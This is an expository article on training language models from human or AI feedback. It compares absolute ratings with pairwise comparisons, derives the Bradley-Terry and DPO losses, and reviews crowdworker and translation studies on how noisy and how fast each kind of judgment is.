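# Collecting comparisons or absolute scores to train language models whose output quality cannot be controlled

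## Two kinds of feedback and what training does with them

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Much of that writing is wrong or careless, and little of it shows how to follow an instruction, so this stage alone does not produce a good assistant. Developers add a later stage, called preference learning, in which a person or another AI model judges the model's responses and training makes responses like the better ones more likely. The best-known form of preference learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

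The judge can score each response on a fixed scale or pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off: comparisons come naturally to people but carry little information, while scores carry more but are harder to collect. Which kind of feedback works better depends a good deal on how much the responses differ in quality, and a developer who samples them from a model has little control over that.

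### Sampling from a policy

A language model writes a response one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and samples the next token from those probabilities until the response ends. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, a model viewed as a source of responses with probabilities is called a policy. A response is on-policy if it comes from the model being trained, and off-policy if it comes from another model or a person.

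Because the draws are random, the same prompt gives a different response each time. The usual control over this randomness is a number called temperature. With $w$ for a candidate token and $t$ for the temperature, the adjusted probability, as *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) defines it, is

$$\pi^{(t)}(w) = \frac{\pi(w)^{1/t}}{\sum_{w'} \pi(w')^{1/t}}$$

Suppose three possible next tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged. At 0.5 they become 91%, 7% and 2%, and at 2 they become 52%, 28% and 20%.

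A developer cannot get a response of a chosen quality by sampling again or changing the temperature. Somebody has to judge a new sample before anyone knows how good it is, and a lower temperature does not reliably give a better response. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) tested four models on questions with checkable answers in coding, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs, typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For nearly every question the success rate had a single peak, but the temperature at which it peaked varied between questions. On some questions the model was always right at temperature zero and got worse as the temperature rose. On others it was always wrong at temperature zero, and the success rate rose with temperature before it fell. A developer who treated the low-temperature response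 as the good one and the high-temperature response as the bad one would rank them in the wrong order on many questions of the second kind.

Raising the sampling temperature far enough lowers output quality on average. In *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025), raising the temperature of OLMo-7B from 0.5 to 2 made its writing more original but worse. *Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) traces the loss of accuracy in mathematics to wrong tokens at a few sensitive positions. A high-temperature sample can therefore be bad, but its faults may come only from the sampling, so a judge may learn little from them about the mistakes the model makes at ordinary settings.

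A developer can get a response of known lower quality by asking a model for one. *Apertus* (2025), the paper on an open language model of that name, includes a prompt that tells a model to make a given response obviously worse along one new dimension, for instance by adding wrong facts or leaving out key parts. The developer then knows which response is better before any judge compares them. With plain samples from one policy, the developer doesn't know the order in advance, and the quality spread, meaning how much the responses to one prompt differ in quality, depends on what the model happens to produce.

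### Absolute scores and comparisons

An absolute score, or rating, is a number given to one response on a fixed scale. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) gives a typical example, a scale from 1 to 7 for an AI judge that sees only one request and one response. A 7 is complete and correct. A 5 is acceptable but has noticeable flaws, such as a clumsy sentence or a small factual error. A 4 has real problems, such as a clear error or a noticeable departure from the question. A 2 is largely incoherent, and a 1 is unusable. Because these descriptions define the numbers, a 5 for a poem should mean roughly the same level of quality as a 5 for a tax question. Some developers break the judgment up further with a rubric, a list of criteria whose points add up to the score.

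A comparison, or preference label, records which of two responses to the same prompt is better. The better one is called the chosen response and the other the rejected response. If both also have ratings, the rating gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes comparisons as easier to collect and less noisy than ratings, but points out that a comparison doesn't show whether both responses are good, both are bad, or one is good and the other bad.

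Graded comparisons fall between the two formats. They record the strength of a preference as well as its direction, but do not place either response on a fixed scale. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) had annotators choose among six verdicts, from "Response 1 is much better" through "slightly better" to the same verdicts in favour of Response 2. Annotators could not call a tie, though they could declare both responses invalid.

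### Reward models

Nobody can judge every response a policy produces in training, so developers often train a reward model, which learns from a limited set of judgments to give any response a number. It is usually a language model with an extra layer that turns its internal representation at the end of the response into a single value $r(x, y)$.

For comparisons, the standard bridge between labels and numbers is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every response has a hidden quality $r$, and that the chance of a judge preferring one response depends only on the difference:

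$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so a difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) says that fatigue, ambiguity, differences in expertise and disagreement about values also shape preference labels, and treats the formula as an approximation that is useful because it gives a simple loss.

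The loss is the number that training tries to make small. With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the reward model gives both responses the same score, the loss on that pair is 0.69. If it scores the chosen response two units higher than the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it scores it two units lower, the loss rises to 2.13. Training on many pairs therefore raises the scores of chosen responses and lowers those of rejected ones.

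When the labels include a strength $m$, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better", the loss can use it. One variant subtracts $m$ from the difference inside $\sigma$, which pushes the two scores at least that far apart. Wang and colleagues introduced another that multiplies the whole loss by $m$, so a "much better" pair counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) keeps this weighted loss for its conventional reward models. It also trains newer, generative reward models, which write a critique of the response and derive a score from it.

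For ratings the loss is simpler. A regression reward model learns to predict the score $s$ directly, and its loss is the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}} = \big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2$$

The two losses constrain the reward model's scores differently. Adding 10 to a trained reward model's score for every response to one prompt doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss, because the 10 cancels out of every difference. Under the squared-error loss, the same change makes the predictions for that prompt wrong by 10. Zhao states more generally that adding any function of the prompt alone to a Bradley-Terry reward leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary for each prompt separately.

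The regression models of Wang and colleagues gave scores that typically stayed within the 0-to-4 range of their training ratings and kept the meaning of those ratings, so a developer can use a regression model to discard every response that scores below 3. The scores of their best Bradley-Terry model on a standard test ran from −33.5 to about 2.7. Bradley-Terry scores can safely be used only to find which response to a given prompt ranks highest.

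### Trading reward against distance

In reinforcement learning from scores, the policy samples responses, each response receives a number, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If this loop runs unchecked, the policy tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes. For instance, if longer answers won most of the comparisons in the training data, the policy learns to pad its answers.

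Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the same model as it stood before this stage of training. The objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over responses from the policy, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily the divergence is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the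 penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kinds of responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from producing only a single high-scoring answer.

### From that objective to DPO

Running the loop takes a lot of compute and is often unstable, because it involves several models at once and constant sampling. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, optimizes the same objective from comparisons without a separate reward model or sampling during training. The derivation is short and shows exactly what kind of information DPO can use.

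Start with a single prompt $x$. Since the KL divergence is an average log ratio, the objective is the average over the policy's responses of $r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the problem from maximizing into minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

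Now define a new policy that takes the reference model and tilts it toward high reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It sums over every possible response, so it depends on the prompt but not on any particular response. With this definition the quantity to minimize becomes

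$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big) - \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, a reward advantage of 0.2 multiplies the odds of one response against another by $e^2$, or about 7.4. At $\beta = 1$, it multiplies them by only about 1.2.

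This solution is of little direct use, because nobody can sum over all possible responses to find $Z(x)$. The trick is to run it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the prompt's constant. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and both of them contain the identical $\beta \log Z(x)$. In the subtraction it cancels:

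$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Everything left on the right is a probability that a computer can calculate easily. Putting this difference into the Bradley-Terry loss, with the policy in training $\pi_\theta$ in place of the unknown $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

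Training on a comparison raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, both relative to the reference model. The effect is strongest on pairs the policy currently ranks in the wrong order, and it weakens as the policy comes to favour the chosen response.

The cancellation reduces the compute DPO needs, and it also means that only differences in quality matter. Adding a constant to the quality of every response to a prompt does not change the labels, the loss or the best policy, so DPO treats a pair of responses with qualities 1 and 2 the same as a pair with qualities 6 and 7. Standard DPO also has no information about the size of the difference. Training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference, where both log ratios are zero, so every pair begins with the same loss of 0.69 and the same weight, whether the chosen response was far better or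 barely better.

### The label and the training method are separate choices

What kind of feedback to collect and how to use it in training are separate decisions. Comparisons and scores can each be used with either DPO or reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues also treat the format of feedback and its use in training as separate stages. People often speak as if comparisons belonged with DPO and scores with reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because DPO's derivation goes straight from comparisons to a policy.

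| Label | Reinforcement learning from scores | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Train a Bradley-Terry reward model on the pairs. Let it score new responses from the policy. | Train the policy directly on the chosen and rejected responses. |
| Absolute scores | Train a regression reward model, or let the judge score each new response. | For each prompt, pair a higher-scoring response with a lower-scoring one. Drop the ties. |

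Wang and colleagues used the methods in the top row. They trained policies with DPO on one set of comparisons, and used the same set to train a reward model for two reinforcement learning algorithms.

One of the original DPO experiments, by Rafailov and colleagues, is an example of the bottom right cell. The task was to continue the opening words of a film review in a positive tone. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and scored them with a sentiment classifier. Four responses make six pairs, so the scores yielded 150,000 preference pairs without any judge comparing two texts directly. Ties are rare with this method because the classifier's scores are finely graded. Human ratings on a short scale are harder to convert into pairs. Wang and colleagues tried this with their ratings and found in early experiments that the pairs were comparatively poor training data for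 a Bradley-Terry reward model. Their explanation was that two responses can both deserve a 3 even when one is preferable.

Converting comparisons into scores is more limited. A Bradley-Terry reward model turns comparisons into numbers, but each prompt's numbers include an arbitrary constant, so comparing responses to the same prompt cannot determine which number corresponds to "acceptable". Some reinforcement learning methods discard that constant anyway by normalizing the scores within each group of responses to the same prompt.

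The columns differ in when the responses are generated. Reinforcement learning samples new responses from the current policy throughout training and needs a numerical score for each. Basic DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, which may be on-policy at the start but become less so as the policy changes.

### Four responses of similar quality

An invented example shows how a narrow spread in quality affects each kind of label. A policy produces four responses to one prompt, with true qualities of 5.1, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.8 on a scale from 1 to 7.

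Suppose four responses have true scores of 5.1, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.8. A perfectly consistent judge who gives whole-number ratings will record 5, 5, 5 and 6. These ratings correctly identify the best response but don't show the order of the other three, because three of the six possible pairs are ties. The ratings also distort the gaps. The three pairs that aren't ties all have a rating gap of 1, while the true differences are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. Rounding can also hide larger differences. Responses of 5.6 and 6.4 would both get a 6, although they differ by more than any two of these four.

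Comparing the six pairs gives six labels, with no ties. To see how reliable the labels are, suppose one point of quality equals one unit on the Bradley-Terry scale.

| Pair | True difference | Chance that the better response wins |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 and 5.4 | 0.1 | 52% |
| 5.1 and 5.3 | 0.2 | 55% |
| 5.1 and 5.4 | 0.3 | 57% |
| 5.4 and 5.8 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5.3 and 5.8 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 5.1 and 5.8 | 0.7 | 67% |

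The best response beats the worst only two times in three, and in the closest pair the better response wins slightly more than half the time. On average, about 3.5 of the six labels will be right, compared with 3 from guessing. Adding judges improves accuracy slowly. For a majority vote to be right 95% of the time, it needs about 21 votes for the best and worst responses and about 1,100 for the closest pair.

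The exact percentages depend on the assumed scale. If judges distinguish quality more reliably, so that one point of quality is worth three Bradley-Terry units, the best response beats the worst 89% of the time, but the better response in the closest pair still wins only 57% of the time. The example also makes ratings look more reliable than they are, because its rater always gives the same response the same score. Real raters vary, and some variation helps when several people rate the same response. If 60% of them give the 5.4 response a 5 and the rest give it a 6, the average recovers the 5.4 lost to rounding.

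A narrow spread in output quality harms ratings mainly by producing ties, which yield no training pairs, and harms comparisons by making labels close to random. The second harm is harder to notice because a developer can see and drop ties, whereas a nearly random label looks like any other and DPO trains on it with full weight. Zhao warns that labels for pairs that are too similar become noisy and expensive.

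One remedy is to compare responses to different prompts, which may differ more in quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports experiments in which such cross-prompt comparisons significantly improved reward models when the same-prompt pairs lacked diversity. The remedy suits reward models better than DPO, because the derivation of the standard DPO loss requires the $\beta \log Z(x)$ terms to cancel, and they do not cancel when the prompts differ.

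Regression reward models have a further difficulty with data like this. On ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 6, a model that ignores the responses and always outputs 5.25 has an average squared error of only 0.19. On ratings of 2, 4, 5 and 7, the best constant guess would have an error of 3.25. Training on the narrow set therefore does little to teach the model what separates better responses from worse ones. If most prompts have ratings like these, the model also gets no examples of responses rated 2. The policy can still produce responses of that quality during reinforcement learning, since it keeps changing and generating new samples. The reward model has to extrapolate for them, and it may well score a rambling, half-coherent response near 5 because no training example had a lower rating.

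## Crowd workers who scored or compared: when comparing is more accurate

When four responses were similar in quality, whole-number ratings produced ties and comparisons produced nearly random labels. Which problem is worse for a developer depends on how noisy people's ratings and comparisons are, and researchers have measured both.

The standard model of noisy comparison is almost a century old. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a law of comparative judgment. In Case V, the version that most later work uses, every item has a true quality, and a person who compares two items perceives the difference between them plus a random error drawn from a bell curve. The person picks the first item if the perceived difference is positive. With $\delta$ for the true difference and $s$ for the typical size of the error (its standard deviation), the chance of picking the better item is

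$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A difference of zero gives 50%, a difference of $s$ gives 84% and a difference of $2s$ gives 98%. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a normal curve in place of the logistic one. It also has a natural counterpart for ratings, in which a person reports an item's true quality plus a bell-curve error of typical size $c$.

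### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each experiment had 100 workers, who earned 20 cents each. Workers were randomly assigned either to give a number for every item or to choose the item with the higher number in each pair. In the age task, for example, one group guessed the ages of ten people from photographs, and the other chose the older person in each pair.

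To measure error the same way in both groups, Shah and colleagues turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher. A tie counted as half an error. Five tasks had correct answers. The tagline and search-result tasks had none, so their "error" is the share of answers on which workers disagreed with each other.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time for the task, comparing | Median time for the task, scoring |
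|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Taglines for a product | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

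Comparing had the lower error in every task, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. A year later, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) reported several different figures for what appear to be the same seven experiments. The scoring error for distances is 20% instead of 46%. For taglines, scoring has a slightly lower error than comparing, 42% against 44%. Comparing has the lower error for search results (31% against 35%) and spelling mistakes (40% against 42%). The gap still exceeds four percentage points only for circles and piano notes.

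Of the seven tasks, the most similar to judging a chatbot's response is probably judging taglines for originality, clarity and relevance, followed by judging search results. In the 2014 figures, comparing was more accurate than scoring by two points on taglines and five on search results. In the 2015 figures, it was two points less accurate on taglines and four points more accurate on search results. The large gaps come from perception and estimation tasks. Estimating the area of a circle, for example, has little in common with judging a chatbot's response.

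### Why scores do not contain the comparison

Comparing can be more accurate than scoring, even though two scores show which item is higher and so appear to contain the comparison and more. The data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, states that no calculation on a set of data can add information about the quantity being measured. By this argument, the workers who scored should have ordered the items at least as well as the workers who compared.

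The theorem is correct, but it covers only comparisons computed from the scores. A person who looks at two photographs and picks the older face makes a new judgment with errors of its own. Shah and colleagues suggest that people do not compare by scoring each item and subtracting. If people did, the two columns of errors would be about the same.

A worker's general tendency to score high or low cannot explain the extra errors either, because someone who guesses every age ten years too high still puts the photographs in the right order. The errors must come from ties or from workers scoring inconsistently from one item to the next. When different people rate the two responses in a pair, their different standards add more noise, which a comparison by one person avoids.

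### Estimating quality from many judgments

A comparison records less information than a score, so comparing can have a lower error rate per judgment and still not be the better method. Shah and colleagues therefore asked how accurately each method recovers the underlying qualities from many noisy judgments.

Their theorem concerns $d$ items and a large number $n$ of judgments, with the ratings spread evenly over the items, or the comparisons evenly over all the pairs. The error $E$ is the average squared error per item that the best possible estimation method makes on the least favourable set of qualities. For ratings it is

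$$E_{\text{rating}} = \frac{d\,c^2}{n}$$

With 10 items and 200 ratings, each item gets 20 ratings and the error is $c^2/20$, as for any average of 20 measurements. For comparisons the theorem gives only a range:

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,s^2}{n} \;\le\; E_{\text{comparing}} \;\le\; \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,s^2}{n}, \qquad \kappa = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2B}{s}\right)\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{2B}{s}\right)\right)$$

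Here $B$ is the furthest that any item's quality may lie from the average.

Both errors are proportional to $d/n$, the number of items divided by the number of judgments. Doubling the number of judgments halves the error of either method, so collecting more judgments never changes which method is more accurate. That depends on the two noise levels and on how far apart the items are, so Shah and colleagues advise a small trial of both methods on items with known answers.

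The theorem can't be used to determine how low the comparison noise has to be. The factor $\kappa$ is at most 0.25, when all the items are almost equally good, and even then the upper limit is 400,000 times the lower one. Comparing is certain to be more accurate only if $s$ is below about $0.11c$, and rating only if $s$ is above about $71c$, so every realistic case is undecided. If the best item may lie one $s$ above the average, the limits are more than 500 million times apart. In the 2015 paper, Shah and colleagues reach the same conclusion about $d/n$ and leave the exact boundary to future work.

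They also tried both methods on the data from three of the tasks. They drew five workers at random from each group, estimated the qualities from those workers' answers, and repeated this 100 times.

| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, scoring | Rank correlation, comparing | Rank correlation, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| Distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
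| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Comparing gave the better ranking in all three tasks. On squared error, the difference is clear only for distances, because the gaps for spelling and piano notes are much smaller than the variation between the 100 runs. The test gave comparing one advantage, because Shah and colleagues rescaled every set of estimates to run from −1 to 1 before measuring the errors. This removed the absolute level, which scores record and comparisons do not.

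The distance task deserves little weight because the two papers report conflicting error rates for it. The 2015 paper reports that workers who scored put 20% of pairs in the wrong order, which would imply a rank correlation of about 0.6. The 2014 paper reports 46%, which would imply about 0.08. Both papers report a correlation of 0.085, which fits only the 2014 error rate. The 2015 error rate may be wrong, or a few workers may have given distances so extreme that they dominated the average of five.

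### How much noise a comparison can have

A simpler calculation, which is not in either paper, gives thresholds that a developer can use. It computes the Fisher information about the difference $\delta$ between two responses, first from one comparison and then from two ratings, one for each response. After many judgments, the variance of the best estimate of $\delta$ is roughly one divided by the total information.

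The difference between two ratings has variance $2c^2$, so two ratings carry information of $1/(2c^2)$, or $0.5/c^2$, whatever the true difference. In Thurstone's model, one comparison carries

$$I(\delta) = \frac{\varphi(\delta/s)^2}{s^2\,\Phi(\delta/s)\,\big(1-\Phi(\delta/s)\big)}$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve. Setting this against $0.5/c^2$ gives the noise level below which comparing reveals more.

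| True difference | Chance that the better response wins | Information in one comparison | Comparing reveals more if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $0.64/s^2$ | $s < 1.13c$ |
| $s$ | 84% | $0.44/s^2$ | $s < 0.94c$ |
| $2s$ | 98% | $0.13/s^2$ | $s < 0.51c$ |
| $3s$ | 99.9% | $0.015/s^2$ | $s < 0.17c$ |

When responses are close in quality, comparing them can reveal more than rating them, even if the comparisons are slightly noisier. When they are far apart, the better response wins almost every time, so another win adds very little information about the size of the gap. Comparing then reveals more only if it has about half the noise of rating, or less.

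The data processing inequality would apply if people compared two responses by rating both in their heads and subtracting. The two errors would then combine, making $s$ equal to $1.41c$, and by the same formula one comparison between equally good responses would carry 64% of the information in the two ratings. Comparing has to be at least 20% less noisy than rating and subtracting to carry more information than the ratings.

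Comparisons meet the standard more easily for DPO, which uses only the order of two responses. Two ratings put the responses in the right order with probability $\Phi(\delta/1.41c)$, so a comparison is right more often whenever $s$ is below $1.41c$, however large the difference. Suppose both kinds of judgment have a noise of one point on a 1-to-7 scale. If the true difference is 0.4 points, a comparison is right 66% of the time and a pair of ratings 61%. If it is 2 points, a comparison is right 98% of the time and a pair of ratings 92%, but the ratings provide almost four times as much information as the comparison about the size of the difference. These figures leave out rounding to whole numbers, which makes the ratings even less accurate.

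It also leaves out an advantage of ratings that grows with the number of responses, because each rating counts in every pair that includes its response. With four responses of about equal quality, and judges reading the same number of responses whether they rate or compare, the threshold for comparing drops from $1.13c$ to $0.92c$. It approaches $0.80c$ as the number of responses grows.

A developer who ranks many samples by comparison also has to decide which pairs to show workers. Shah and colleagues proved that comparing every item with one common item is about as efficient as comparing all the pairs. Comparing them in a chain, the first with the second, the second with the third and so on, is much worse, because errors add up between the first item and the last. They tested five ways of choosing pairs on Mechanical Turk, with 140 workers per task. Comparing all the pairs gave the lowest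 error and the chain gave the highest.

### Whether comparing is faster

In all seven Mechanical Turk tasks, the workers who compared finished sooner, often in about half the time. But these times are for a whole task, and the workers who compared may have answered fewer questions because they saw the items in pairs. If the ten photographs in the age task made five pairs, a rating took 7 seconds and a comparison about 6. If the ten taglines also made five pairs, a rating took 34 seconds and a comparison 50. Some of the times also differ between the two papers. Scoring the distances took 305 seconds in the first paper and 144 in the second, while comparing the paragraphs for spelling mistakes took 144 seconds in the first and 316 in the second.

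Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, timed each question separately. Eight people rated how well ten captions fitted their images, on a scale from 1 to 5. They also answered ten questions about which of two images had the better-fitting caption, and ten about which of two captions fitted the same image better. Ratings took 10.2 seconds on average, and both kinds of comparison took 9.5. The abstract describes comparing as faster, but the results section reports no significant advantage in time. One slow participant accounts for nearly all of the difference. Without that person, the three averages are 9.0, 8.9 and 9.1 seconds.

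Minni and colleagues point out that a comparison requires about twice as much reading, which uses up the time saved on the decision. They contrast this with a companion study of paintings, in which a rating took 27 seconds and a comparison took 10. People can see a painting at a glance, but a page of text takes minutes to read. Reading time therefore probably matters more for people rating chatbot responses than it did for captions, and still more for lawyers grading legal work.

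People agreed more when comparing captions than when rating them. Two raters agreed on 95% of comparisons between captions of different images and 90% of comparisons between captions of the same image. Agreement was 85% when Minni and colleagues converted ratings into comparisons and dropped the ties. But the pairs were easy to compare, because the captions differed by an average of 2.6 points on a five-point scale when they described different images and 1.2 points when they described the same one. If a policy produces responses of similar quality, pairs of them would be much harder to judge.

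*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) tested closer pairs by choosing translation systems of similar quality. The same three professional translators judged each translation in three ways. In the first, they marked every error in one translation at a time. In the second, they marked every error in two translations side by side. In the third, they only said whether one of the two was better or much better, or that they were about the same.

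When translators marked errors in single translations, their agreement was 0.22 for Chinese to English and 0.23 for English to German, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was hardly better with plain comparison, at 0.24 for both, and 19% and 16% of pairs ended in a tie. It was highest when they marked errors in two translations side by side, at 0.25 and 0.36. Translators who saw both versions were also far more likely to treat a shared mistake the same way. In Chinese to English, they marked the same stretch of text in both translations for 67% of such errors, compared with 27% when they saw one translation at a time.

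Song and colleagues estimate that plain comparison costs about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time. This is weak evidence about whether comparing is faster than scoring, because the figure is not a measured time, and marking and classifying every error is much slower than giving a score. The single-translation judgments also date from 2023, and the others from 2024.

### Scoring several responses on one screen

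The advantage of side-by-side marking suggests a third protocol, in which a judge sees several responses together but gives each an absolute score. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on English-to-Japanese translations from nine AI systems and a human. Professional translators saw one to four translations on a screen. They marked the errors in each translation and scored it from 0 to 100 in steps of 5, with a written description for each range of scores.

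| Translations on screen | Time per translated segment | Average gap between two annotators' scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 s | 20.0 points |
| 2 | 55.4 s | 19.0 points |
| 3 | 53.7 s | 17.0 points |
| 4 | 59.3 s | 19.0 points |

Scoring two translations together took 111 seconds, compared with 156 seconds for scoring them separately. The annotators read the source text once instead of twice, and finding an error in one translation helped them find it in the next. Showing three translations on a screen worked best. It was 31% faster per segment than showing one, and annotators disagreed with each other least. The improvement in consistency is less certain than the gain in speed, because when the same annotator scored the same translation twice, the two scores differed by 9.7 points with one translation on the screen, 14.1 with two, 10.5 with three and 8.4 with four.

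A developer who has sampled several responses to one prompt can use this protocol to get both a ranking and absolute scores in a single pass. Its 21-step scale also leaves fewer ties than a scale from 1 to 7. A response's score may depend on the others shown with it, but the effect was small, as a stronger translation on the same screen lowered a score by about half a point out of 100.

Two translations on the same screen also received closer scores, differing by 13 to 15 points on average, compared with 22 for translations scored one at a time. Zouhar and colleagues interpret this as greater consistency, which is plausible because random errors in two separate scores increase the average gap between them. A developer who keeps only pairs with a large rating gap would need a lower cutoff for side-by-side scores.

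## Chatbot responses both rated and compared: Alpaca-7B and HelpSteer2

A translator can check a translation against its source, but most chatbot prompts have many acceptable answers, so evidence from translators may not apply to people who judge chatbots. Two research groups had people both rate and compare the same chatbot responses, then trained reward models on both kinds of label. Their results look contradictory, because ratings and comparisons were inconsistent for most pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small model, but matched closely in the HelpSteer2 data set.

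### Five responses from one weak model

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, sampled five responses from Alpaca-7B to each of about 5,200 prompts. Nobody selected the responses for quality, so they are like those available to a developer who can only sample from one policy. Alpaca-7B is very weak by current standards, and its responses were at most 128 tokens long, so the exact percentages may not hold for a modern chatbot.

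Workers on Mechanical Turk judged 500 pairs of these responses. Thirteen workers rated single responses from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the two responses in a pair. The second group could call a pair equal but were told to do so sparingly. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, also rated and compared responses, on a much larger scale.

About 80% of the responses got a rating above 4, the middle of the scale. People often gave a perfect 7, while GPT-3.5 mostly gave a 5 or a 6. Ratings this close together produce many ties. Human ratings tied on 40.8% of pairs, and human comparisons on 30.9%. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 57.4% and 47.1%.

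Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings into comparisons and checked them against the direct comparisons. The two disagreed on 59.4% of pairs when people judged the responses and on 58% when GPT-3.5 did. Both figures treat a tie as a separate verdict, so a pair rated 5 and 5 counts as a disagreement if the workers who compared it preferred either response. Adding up the cells of their tables separates disagreements that involve a tie from those in which the ratings and the direct comparison favored opposite responses.

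| Verdicts on the same pair | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Both tied | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| Ratings tied, comparison picked a winner | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Comparison tied, ratings picked a winner | 17.5% | 19.4% |

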